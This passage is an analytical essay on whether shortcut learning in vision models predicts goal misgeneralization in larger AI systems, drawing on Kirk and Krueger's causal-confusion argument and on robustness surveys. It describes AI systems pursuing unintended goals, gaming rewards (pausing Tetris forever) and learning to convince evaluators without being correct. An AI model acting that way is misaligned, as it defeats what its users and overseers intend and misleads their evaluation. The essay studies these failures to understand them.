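# What scale trends in visual shortcut reliance suggest about goal misgeneralization in larger models

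## Shortcuts, distribution shifts and learned goals

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning system solves its task using features that merely correlate with the right answer. For example, a system may recognize cows by the grass under them, then make errors when a cow stands on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped a wide range of such cases under that name. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of systems that act. Such a system does well in training, but in new circumstances it competently pursues a goal its trainers did not intend, because pursuing that goal earned the same reward in training.

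Researchers have measured shortcut learning in vision models over a wide range of model and dataset sizes. They know goal misgeneralization mostly from demonstrations, many of them built deliberately, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists how the problem relates to scale as future work. People therefore use the vision results to argue about what goals larger systems will learn. Some expect these systems to keep acquiring unintended goals, as vision models keep acquiring shortcuts. Others think broad data solved the problem in vision and will also solve it for goals.

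### How a classifier comes to use a shortcut

An image classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out a label. Training starts from pictures that people have already labelled. For each one, a loss function measures how bad the model's answer is, and the training program averages these losses and adjusts the parameters, over and over, in the direction that lowers the average. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the quantity as

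$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model and $l$ the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to how $f$ arrived at its answer.

Suppose a harbour office wants to tell fishing boats from ferries and has 1,000 photographs of each. The fishing boats mostly leave at dawn, so 950 of their photographs have an orange sky. The ferries run by day, so only 50 of theirs do. A model that uses only the colour of the sky classifies 95% of the photographs correctly. A model that uses only the hull and deck may do no better, because some vessels are far away or half hidden. A model that uses both will probably do better than either, because the sky helps when the hull is unclear. Training therefore rewards reliance on the sky even when the hull is visible.

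A cue is any input feature that a model can use to predict the right answer or choose an action. The hull and the sky are both cues. The sky is also a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts well on the training data but is not what the task is about. A shortcut can fail on other data, as the sky does in a photo of a fishing boat taken at noon.

The intended task depends on what people want, and the training data may not show which rule that is. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem of telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A model could solve the problem by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on those pictures can't reveal which rule a model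 has learned. A simple network learned location, and it fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used that shortcut. A system's architecture, loss and training procedure give it an inductive bias, a built-in tendency toward some rules over others, which determines the rule it learns when the data permit several.

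### Changes between training and use

A model's training distribution is the range of situations its training data come from and how often each one occurs. In the harbour example, it includes many fishing boats at dawn, a few at noon and perhaps none in snow.

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons, where the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog". Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to right answers. The book's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States. A system that learned the word used in one region will be wrong in a region that uses another, even though the drink looks the same. Concept shift usually happens because something the system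 doesn't observe has changed, in this case the region. If the region were one of the inputs, moving to a new region would be a covariate shift instead.

Shortcut failures in vision mostly occur under covariate shift. If the harbour office starts taking all its photographs at noon, the correct label for any given picture stays the same, but sky colour no longer predicts it. A model that used the hull would lose little accuracy. Under concept shift, the correct label for the same picture can change, so every cue in it may become unreliable.

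Preparing for a distribution shift requires some assumption about the shift, because no learner could prepare if every label could swap while the pictures stayed the same. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training, so it can't correct for inputs that have zero probability in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes, among the conditions for learning that survives a shift, training environments that vary enough to reveal unstable cues and a learning rule that prefers stable structure over shortcuts. Varied data can meet the first condition without the second, so a model may still rely slightly on the sky as long as the sky predicts the correct label more often than not.

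### Two training regimes and several meanings of scale

For years, vision models were usually trained on ImageNet, learning from 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 fixed classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark's annual competition. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million captioned images from the web by picking out which caption belonged to which image. Later models of this kind have used billions. Snow in a picture helps a model match it to the caption "polar bear", so this training also rewards shortcuts, but on a far more varied set of pictures.

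CLIP thus differs from an ImageNet model in the amount of data, the kind of data and the form of supervision, and the word "scale" hides such differences. It can mean model size (the number of parameters), data size (the number of examples) or training compute (the amount of calculation). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples processed. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer examples.

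A model can go through its data many times, so it can process more examples than its dataset contains. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) uses this to isolate the effect of data size, comparing a model that passes 100 times through a billion examples with one that uses the same compute to pass once through 100 billion. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) varied model size, distinct examples and examples processed separately, and found that increasing one can be useless without increasing another. When runs stopped at 3 or 13 billion examples processed, their two smallest models gained nothing or got worse as the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. At 34 billion, the larger dataset clearly gave better results, so someone who saw only the shorter runs could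 wrongly conclude that data size does not matter.

Curation, the filtering or balancing of training data, concerns data quality and is separate from data size. CLIP's data was curated from the beginning. Radford and colleagues searched for images with 500,000 queries and capped each query at 20,000 pairs so that common subjects would not swamp rare ones. Descriptions of later models often omit curation. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), which holds architecture, training recipe and compute fixed and varies only curation, notes that work on vision-language models typically describes its data only as so many billion image-text pairs. That is not enough information, because the data can change the scaling trend. Cherti and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with their own, which had the same architectures and nearly the same recipe but a different web dataset. By their fitted curves, ten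 times the compute cuts the ImageNet error rate by about 31% on OpenAI's data and about 22% on theirs.

These factors tend to rise together in released models, so simply comparing large models with small ones cannot show which factor caused a difference. To separate these effects, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, supplemented their survey of 194 models with matched comparisons in which only the model size or only the training dataset differs.

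### Learned goals

Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. They act in an environment and receive a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour brings more of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. Their best-known agent ran to the end of a game level instead of seeking the coin. They make "appears to optimise" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it comes from something that maximises some reward and another in which it comes from a mechanical policy with no aim. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average.

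Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. Two settings of a model's parameters can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the trained model is still capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. A model counts as capable if a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. A goal here is a description of behaviour, and the model need not represent it internally or want anything.

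A proxy goal is an unintended goal that coincides with the intended one throughout training. Langosco and colleagues use the term more loosely, for goals that only correlate with the intended one in training. They expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or brings more frequent reward.

Capability misgeneralization is incompetence in new situations, with no coherent wrong goal. Shah and colleagues produced both this failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle. It kept collecting penalties, although it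 could observe them, and scored lower than an agent that did nothing would have.

Making a model more capable can worsen the effects of a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of what earns reward. It notes that if the reward model is biased, a better world model lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This is one reason why evidence that larger models have better abilities does not settle what they will use those abilities for.

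Both failures differ from a wrongly specified reward, in which the trainers score the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that learned from people's feedback on their answers and became better at convincing the evaluators without being correct more often. That feedback was faulty, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. Geirhos and colleagues count a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing as an example of shortcut learning. Under the distinction used here, it is an example of a wrongly specified reward, because pausing was rewarded in training and the problem appeared without any change of situation.

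### Borderline cases

A household robot might be trained with rewards for bringing a mug, in kitchens where every mug was red and little else was. If a new kitchen had a white mug and a red sugar bowl on the counter, the robot might bring the bowl. It may have learned the right goal but mistaken the bowl for a mug because of an ordinary visual shortcut. Or it may have told the two apart and brought the red one anyway, which would suggest that it had learned the wrong goal. Observing a single delivery isn't enough to tell which happened.

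The two definitions can give different results for this robot. Under Langosco's definition, both versions may count as goal misgeneralization, because the robot moves capably towards something and earns no reward. Under Shah's, the robot's failure counts only if brief tuning would get it to fetch white mugs, so a robot that has never learned to tell mugs from bowls has a capability failure instead. If a network has no separate parts for beliefs and goals, there may be no further fact about which of the two is at fault. Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the wrong goal as one that "might not recognize the coin" in a new place.

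Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure that better perception would not fix. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, always at restaurants. When the pandemic comes, it knows that she now prefers video calls but still books restaurants. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof that such agents are possible. If two goals require the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour in some situation outside training, training can produce an agent with a correct model of the world and the wrong goal. The proof does not show how often this happens.

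InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its trainers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions and that it learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and may have preferred such replies. In that case, the model generalized correctly from a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues leave open whether the reward was at fault.

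The harbour classifier is also a borderline case. It sorts skies very competently, and on a generous reading of Shah's definition, that counts as a misgeneralized goal. On that reading, every shortcut of this kind is goal misgeneralization by definition, so inferring one from the other is trivial. The dispute is about systems that act over many steps and may recognise full well what their trainers wanted. Vision research has measured how reliance on shortcuts changes as models and datasets grow. What, if anything, can we infer from those trends about whether larger systems will competently pursue goals their trainers did not intend?

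## The argument from shortcuts to goals, premise by premise

The case for expecting unintended goals in larger systems starts from how training works. It has four premises:

1. Training rewards any cue that fits the training distribution, whether or not the task is about that cue.
2. Greater scale improves the fit. It therefore causes redistribution, meaning less reliance on some shortcuts and more on others, and does not end the reliance.
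3. Systems learn goals by the same process by which they learn to recognise objects.
4. Use will bring genuinely novel shifts, meaning changes in inputs or circumstances that the training data did not contain in any similar form.

Hence larger models may competently pursue goals their trainers did not intend.

The rival argument starts from what happened in vision:

1. Scale and broad data made perception robust. Broad data is data varied enough that shortcuts often fail within training itself.
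2. Goals are learned concepts too, just as "polar bear" is.
3. Trainers can make the data that teach goals broad in the same way.

Hence broad data will make learned goals robust.

### Where the two arguments disagree

Both sides accept that training rewards any solution that fits the training data. Both also assume that systems learn goals in much the same way they learn visual concepts. If that assumption is false, trends in vision aren't evidence for either conclusion. The two sides disagree about whether scale reduces reliance on shortcuts or only changes which shortcuts models use, and about whether models will encounter shifts in deployment unlike anything in the training data.

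The claim that scale only moves reliance does not follow from better fit alone. In the harbour example, the sky helps the model only when the hull is unclear. A larger model that recognizes distant hulls better gains less from the sky, so a better fit could mean less reliance on the shortcut. This does not apply when training is ambiguous, meaning that two cues or goals earn the same score. If every fishing boat had an orange sky and no ferry did, a better fit would not require the model to stop using the sky. How much scale helps therefore depends on how often the shortcut fails in training, which researchers have to measure.

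The dispute about novelty is harder to settle by measurement. Broad training data helps when the changes after deployment resemble variation in that data. Pessimists point out that people will want AI systems to do tasks that people can't do themselves, so nobody can collect human demonstrations of them.

Each argument also has a gap. The four pessimistic premises imply that something will go wrong after a novel shift, but the result could just as well be capability misgeneralization, in which the system no longer acts competently. To conclude that the system will competently pursue a wrong goal, the argument needs the further premise that competence survives the shift better than the goal does. The optimistic argument assumes that a model that recognises a concept will also pursue it, but a model could tell good outcomes from bad ones in any setting and still pursue something else.

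A little direct evidence supports the assumption the two sides share. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) examined rewards that a model learns from preferences between behaviours. These rewards were highly sensitive to spurious features, and raising the model's capacity did not make them robust. But the tasks were robotic control problems with limited preference data and no pretraining, so the result may only reflect the difficulty of learning a hard task from few examples.

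### Kirk and Krueger's version

The closest published version of the pessimistic argument is a 2022 post by Robert Kirk and David Krueger on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They dispute the scaling hypothesis, roughly the view that ever larger models, trained with a simple loss on ever more static data, will provide a strong foundation for generally competent AI. They argue that such training produces causal confusion, in which a model is wrong about what causes what in the world.

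They distinguish three things people hope scaling will produce: high competence, an understanding of human concepts, and reasoning that uses those concepts. They think causal confusion is likely to prevent reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent understanding them, and less likely still to prevent competence. This ranking is relevant to the gap in the four-premise argument because it implies that systems are more likely to become competent than to gain the understanding and reasoning that alignment depends on. However, the ranking is a judgement that they don't derive from the theory.

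The opening illustration comes from DALL-E 2, an image generator. Given the prompt "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers", it drew a red sign in eight pictures out of ten, perhaps because stop signs in its training data were almost always red. A commenter blamed a narrower cause, the training of CLIP, a model that DALL-E 2 relies on. The captions CLIP had to tell apart in training were nearly always very different, so it rarely had to distinguish a green sign among red flowers from a red sign among green ones. The commenter expected the error to vanish if training included more captions that were almost right. In both explanations, the model learned what its training distribution rewarded, but they differ on whether better data would fix the problem.

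### The shorts and ice-cream calculation

Kirk and Krueger's theoretical step is meant to show that for some problems no amount of varied data is enough. They adapted it from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), whose corresponding author is Krueger. In their example, a model that predicts whether a person will buy ice cream is given whether the person is wearing shorts, but not whether the sun is out.

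Some invented numbers show how the step works. Shorts-wearers buy ice cream with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.1 without it. In the town that supplies the training data, 80% of the shorts-wearers were out on sunny days. The model can lower its average loss no further than by learning the overall frequency:

$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

In a second town, only 20% of the shorts-wearers were out on sunny days. The true frequency there is

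$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

so the model is badly wrong. This is concept shift, and the unobserved change is in the weather.

Adding data from the second town would not fully correct the model. With equal amounts of data from both towns, half the shorts-wearers are in sun, so the model learns 0.50, which is too low for the first town and too high for the second. If nine tenths of the data came from the second town, the model would learn about 0.31, which is closer but still wrong. Even infinite data would not help, because the error comes from the mixture, not the sample size.

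Kirk and Krueger see two ways to avoid this problem. The training data could have the same share of sun as the place where the model is used, or each example could be labeled with its town. The labels would let the model learn 0.74 for one town and 0.26 for the other without observing the weather. Without such labels, they say, ordinary training can never produce a model free of causal confusion.

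### Inferring the hidden variable

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the climate is hidden from the model. If the model's input includes the last hundred passers-by, and most of them are carrying umbrellas, it can infer what kind of town it is in and predict 0.26.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, turned this idea into a training method. They draw a sequence of examples from a single environment and have the model predict each label from the current input together with the earlier inputs, whose labels it doesn't see. They proved that with no earlier inputs the model behaves like the ordinary pooled one, which in the example means answering 0.50. As the context grows, the model approaches a predictor that knows the environment:

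$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$, $X$ is the current input, $C_t$ is a context of length $t$ and $E$ is the environment. The proof assumes that the context eventually reveals whatever features of the environment matter for the label. Another theorem covers environments absent from training, but only those that resemble some training environment more than they resemble a training environment with its labels swapped. This theorem also assumes a particular statistical form for the data. It shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that training will find it.

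The method needs examples grouped by environment, a requirement similar to the domain labels Kirk and Krueger said were necessary. Text already comes grouped, because the sentences of one document share a setting, and language models learn to use that setting without labels. A language model reading a long document therefore has information about its environment that a classifier looking at one photograph lacks, so "never" is too strong for models of this kind.

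A commenter under the post made a related objection, headed *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution and "x-risk" for existential risk). The commenter argued that a deep network can invent variables that are not in its data, such as "something that leads to shorts, sunscreen and ice cream", but granted that this does not enable anyone to act on them. Mendel discovered that something carried inheritance long before anyone could edit a gene. Kirk replied that, without domain labels or data from interventions, a model trained on static data could guess at hidden variables but could never know which variables, or which of their values, were correct. He pointed out that Mendel had to intervene to make his discovery. Kirk's claim is too strong for prediction, because Gupta and colleagues' theorem describes conditions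 in which unlabelled context is enough. It has more force when a model has to choose what to do.

### From prediction to control

The second half of Kirk and Krueger's argument concerns models that learn to predict and are then used to make decisions. Suppose that in the same weather, people in trousers buy ice cream at the same rate as people in shorts, so clothing has no effect. But in the first town, only 20% of the trouser-wearers were out in the sun. The model learns that the probability of buying ice cream is 0.74 for people in shorts and 0.26 for people in trousers, and both figures are right. If an ice-cream seller's assistant mistook this difference for an effect of clothing, it would hand out free shorts and predict that sales to those customers would nearly triple, when in fact they would not change.

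Statisticians write $P(Y \mid X)$ for how often $Y$ occurs when $X$ is observed, and $P(Y \mid do(X))$ for how often it occurs when someone brings $X$ about. A later post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, uses this distinction to restate the worry. It says that models learn the first quantity from static data but need the second to deal with users and the world. The *Risk Extrapolation* paper says that non-causal relationships can support good predictions across many settings, but that deciding which interventions to perform requires a truly causal model.

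Context helps less here than it did with prediction. An assistant that recognised the cloudier town would still find that a larger share of people in shorts than in trousers had been out in the sun. If 20% of those in shorts and 5% of those in trousers had been, it would correctly predict 0.26 and 0.14 for the two groups, but it might still hand out shorts. It would have to know the day's weather, or try handing out shorts, to learn that they have no effect.

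A model that acts is also more likely to face unfamiliar situations than one that only predicts, because its actions can create circumstances that were absent from its training data. It may create them faster than anyone can collect new data and retrain it.

The steps so far do not lead to a wrong goal. The ice-cream assistant is pursuing what the seller wants and fails because of a false belief. It would have a wrong goal if training had taught it to get people into shorts as an end in itself, because shorts were correlated with reward. Kirk and Krueger allow for both outcomes, and say that a wrong goal could arise if the model's internal representation of its goal is itself causally confused. They do not show that training would produce such a representation.

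The comment about existential risk also argued that causal confusion is much more a problem of capabilities than of alignment. Kirk answered that the post was mainly about whether scaled-up static training would produce a causally sound model, and that a system deserving to be called artificial general intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused. That reply fits poorly with the four-premise argument. If causal confusion keeps a system from being generally intelligent, it is a reason to expect weaker systems, and the most capable ones would have to get their wrong goals from another source. The post itself is less sweeping, since it treats high competence as the thing confusion is least likely to prevent.

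Kirk and Krueger reduce the dispute to four cruxes:

1. Do the training data contain spurious correlations?
2. Will large-scale pretraining pick them up?
3. Will putting the models to work in interactive and control settings bring changes too sudden for continual learning to handle?
4. Can fine-tuning correct or override the spurious correlations in what a model learned during pretraining?

They expected the answers to the first three questions to be yes, at least to some extent. They thought the question about fine-tuning was the most important and the most uncertain. One commenter asked why a model could not fail at the start of fine-tuning, learn better, and stop being confused. They replied that further training with the same kind of loss may only teach the model the correlations in the new environment. In the example, retraining in the second town would move the estimate from 0.74 to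 0.26 and teach the model nothing about what shorts do. They said it would be better for the model to learn by acting in the environment where it will be used, but they left open whether that would be enough. Another commenter pointed to evidence that retraining only a network's last layer can be enough, because the network has already learned the right features but does not use them.

### Learning about causes from text

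The most discussed objection was that language models can read about causation. Their training data include general lessons, such as "correlation is not causation", and particular facts, such as "the moon causes the tides". The commenter who raised this objection said that people also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own controlled trials. Someone countered that people begin as babies who drop things and test their parents' limits, which are experiments of a sort. The commenter replied that such play teaches basic physics, but the modern understanding of causation took centuries to develop, and people who haven't studied it make spurious causal inferences all the time.

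The authors replied by distinguishing a model's behaviour from its internal reasoning. They agreed that models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causes, which takes some causal reasoning, but doubted that a reasonable amount of scaling would make the skill robust. They were more sceptical that a model would apply what it had read to its own internal computations. They still found the idea plausible and said they would like to see a proof of concept.

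*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learned purely by imitating recordings of an expert. In each recording, the expert changed five linked variables one at a time to see what each affected, then used what it had found to raise a chosen variable. Variable D never influenced variable E in these recordings, but it was the strongest influence on E in the systems used to test the agent. The agent experimented, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules or correlations. The agent had to be able to experiment during the test, because watching was not enough.

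In another of their experiments, the rewarded object in training was always the odd one out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature the agents should pursue. The agents also learned to predict short explanations in English. When each feature later singled out a different object, agents whose explanations had mentioned shape chose the one with the unique shape, and those whose explanations had mentioned texture or colour followed that feature. The explanations therefore affected what the agents did as well as what they could describe. This is good evidence for the optimists, though it comes from a simple world with three candidate features and explanations that always named the intended one. Trainers who don't foresee that two goals will lead to different behaviour may not think to write an explanation that distinguishes them.

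It is less clear how reliably larger models reason about causes. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to test whether they could deduce causal links from statements about what would have happened otherwise. Larger models were better at deducing that a link was absent, but not that one was present, a task on which the models did no better than guessing. Those models are now old, but *CausalGame* (2026) found that frontier language-model agents also failed to identify the hidden causal mechanisms in its games. In one family of games, only two runs, about 0.3% of the total, reached the best outcome, and both scored zero for causal reasoning, so the agents had got there by trial and error. Allowing more computation for reasoning at the time of use changed scores by less than one percentage point, but that is little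 evidence about the effects of model size, data size or training compute.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes the literature's support for Kirk and Krueger's claim as mixed. Lampinen and colleagues' results make it hard to maintain that passive training rules out causal skill. It remains unclear how dependably a model uses that skill in a situation nobody has explained to it.

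### The compression argument

Another commenter expected scale itself to remove causal confusion. On this view, a model that predicts well has found a compact description of its data. Spurious patterns are shallow and compress the data only a little, and since they point in many directions, they should tend to cancel out. As models grow and compress better, fewer strategies can match their performance, but the true causal structure is always among them. A direct link from shorts to ice cream would eventually lengthen the description more than it shortened it, once the model had to account for everything else it knew about shorts, ice cream and the sun. Kirk and Krueger had anticipated a similar view in the post, calling it speculative but not dismissing it.

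The argument explains what a large model will learn better than it explains what the model will rely on. Even with a perfect understanding of sunshine, a model that can't see the sky must still make a prediction about a person in shorts, and its best answer in the first town is still 0.74. Another commenter described this outcome, in which the model finds the simple causal account but also keeps the spurious correlations, uncertain which of them are real, much as people do. Whether such a model hands out shorts depends on which part of its knowledge it uses when it acts. The proponent of the compression argument also admitted that observational data cannot, in general, rule out a hidden common cause.

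*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) tests how scale affects models that learn to play video games by imitating people. Such a model can go wrong by relying on what accompanies the player's action instead of what prompted it. In the paper's toy version, an agent has to brake for an obstacle, but it can also see a brake light from the previous moment, which predicts braking well. A linear model could in principle solve the task, but training failed to find that solution. Deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle, and did so sooner. In models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play, causal scores rose with model size and the amount of training.

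This counts against the claim that scale only moves reliance from one shortcut to another. It does not address the hidden-variable step, because the obstacle in the toy task is visible. The same project also shows that behaviour alone can reveal little about a goal. One game required the player to press three red buttons to open a door, and the human players often pressed them in passing, while turning around. The trained model pressed all three in about 20% of trials. When given a text instruction to press the red button, it did so in about 80%, so Yue and colleagues suggest that the instruction helped it infer what the players were trying to do.

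### What image benchmarks can test

In most image benchmarks, the correct label for each image is fixed. A photograph of a cow on a beach shows a cow in any dataset, and no unobserved variable could change that. A model that labelled every possible image correctly would therefore be right on every dataset, whatever mix of images it was trained on. These benchmarks have no hidden variable like the weather in the shorts and ice-cream example, so their results neither confirm nor refute that step of the argument.

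Colored MNIST is an exception. It is a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the training label better than their shape does. The link between colour and label varies in strength between groups of training images and reverses in the test images. *Risk Extrapolation* penalised a model for doing better on some groups than on others. As the penalty increased, the model learned to ignore colour, though its training score got worse. The method only works if someone has sorted the images into groups. According to Gupta and colleagues, as of 2023 no technique designed for new environments had convincingly beaten ordinary training across the standard benchmarks.

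One commenter complained that standard training can't avoid even shortcuts that have counterexamples in the training data, such as those in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually, but not always, matches the type of bird. The reply was that more data and compute could probably solve most ordinary shortcut problems like this, and that the post was about failures that would remain. So if larger vision models rely less on backgrounds, that would be evidence against the premise that scale only redistributes reliance, but it wouldn't affect Kirk and Krueger's argument about hidden causes.

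## How shortcut reliance changes with model size, data size and curation

Accuracy on a standard test set is a poor measure of shortcut reliance, because a shortcut gives the right answer on most test images. Researchers therefore use other measures, and some of their disagreement about how scale affects shortcut reliance comes from using different ones.

### Worst-group accuracy and effective robustness

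To find worst-group accuracy, researchers sort the test pictures into groups by correct label and by shortcut, measure accuracy in each group and report the lowest figure. The harbour photographs make four groups: 950 fishing boats under an orange sky, 50 fishing boats by day, 950 ferries by day and 50 ferries under an orange sky. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of each large group right, 60% of the fishing boats by day and 50% of the ferries under an orange sky. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, but its worst-group accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing between the two labels.

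Other faults can produce a low score. A classifier that calls nearly everything a fishing boat will do badly on ferries whatever the sky looks like, and one that recognises boats poorly will do badly in every group. Likewise, a model can raise its worst-group accuracy just by getting better at recognising boats in general. The clearest sign of a shortcut is a large gap in accuracy between groups where the shortcut points to the right label and groups where it points to the wrong one.

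Effective robustness is accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced it with an example of two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B gets more pictures right after the shift, but A loses much less. To compare them fairly, researchers fit a baseline $\beta$ to the scores of many ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

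$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with A's standard score usually get 68% on the shifted test, and those with B's usually get 80%, then A has an effective robustness of 7 points and B has −4.

This measure doesn't require anyone to list the shortcuts in advance, but it also doesn't show which cue caused a loss. Another weakness is that the original version takes standard accuracy from a single test set, usually ImageNet's, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage over web-trained models on that test set, which lowers the baseline for web-trained models and can make them look more robust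 than they are.

### A survey of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy in the 194 public vision-language models, which have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They used the models zero-shot, meaning without extra training for the task. Each model compared a picture with captions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and chose the best match. Any shortcuts it used therefore came from its original training data.

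One of the two tests uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the model has to say whether a person's hair is blonde. Few of the blonde people are men, so gender is a shortcut, and models usually have the lowest accuracy on blonde men. In the other test, UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, and both the background and the object are shortcuts. In one of the eight groups, a country car appears in a city scene beside a city object, so both shortcuts point to the wrong answer.

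The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group (one shortcut) | UrbanCars worst group (two shortcuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size barely predicts performance on the worst group in UrbanCars, although larger models are usually better at naming objects. ImageNet accuracy predicts it only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models with about 83% ImageNet accuracy scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

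Sarridis and colleagues also analyzed groups of UrbanCars pictures separately. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where the background and the second object both matched the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. For data size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right. This result is the survey's best support for the premise that scale doesn't end reliance on shortcuts. But the correlation with model size was still slightly positive for the pictures with two conflicts, so larger models were not generally worse at them.

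Sarridis and colleagues' matched comparisons include 11 sets of models that differ only in size, which give 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. On ImageNet, the larger model was more accurate in 25 of the 26, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, the larger model did worse in 16, and scores fell by 0.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12, worse in 13 and the same in one, and scores fell by 4.2 points on average.

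That average loss on UrbanCars is weaker evidence than it seems. The 26 comparisons include every pair within the 11 sets, so a single odd model can affect several of them. Nine of the pairs come from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, both trained on Google's WebLI data, and these lost about 15 points on average. The other 17 gained about 1.5. Scores also varied erratically within sets. In one set of four models, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as size increased. These figures show no steady effect of model size on UrbanCars, but they don't show that larger models rely more on shortcuts.

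The tests have other limits. Zero-shot results depend on the wording of the captions, and if the captions favour country cars, a model will do badly on city cars whatever the background. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 caption templates, the UrbanCars correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for model size and from 0.41 to 0.49 for data size. The cars are also pasted into their scenes, so a model may respond differently to a real photograph of a pickup in a street. The survey also can't show what happens above 3.6 billion parameters.

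### More data, more varied data and better data

Larger datasets are often more varied too, so the correlations for data size do not separate the effects of size and variety. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses effective robustness to try to separate them. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. Either CLIP's data or its training method could explain the difference.

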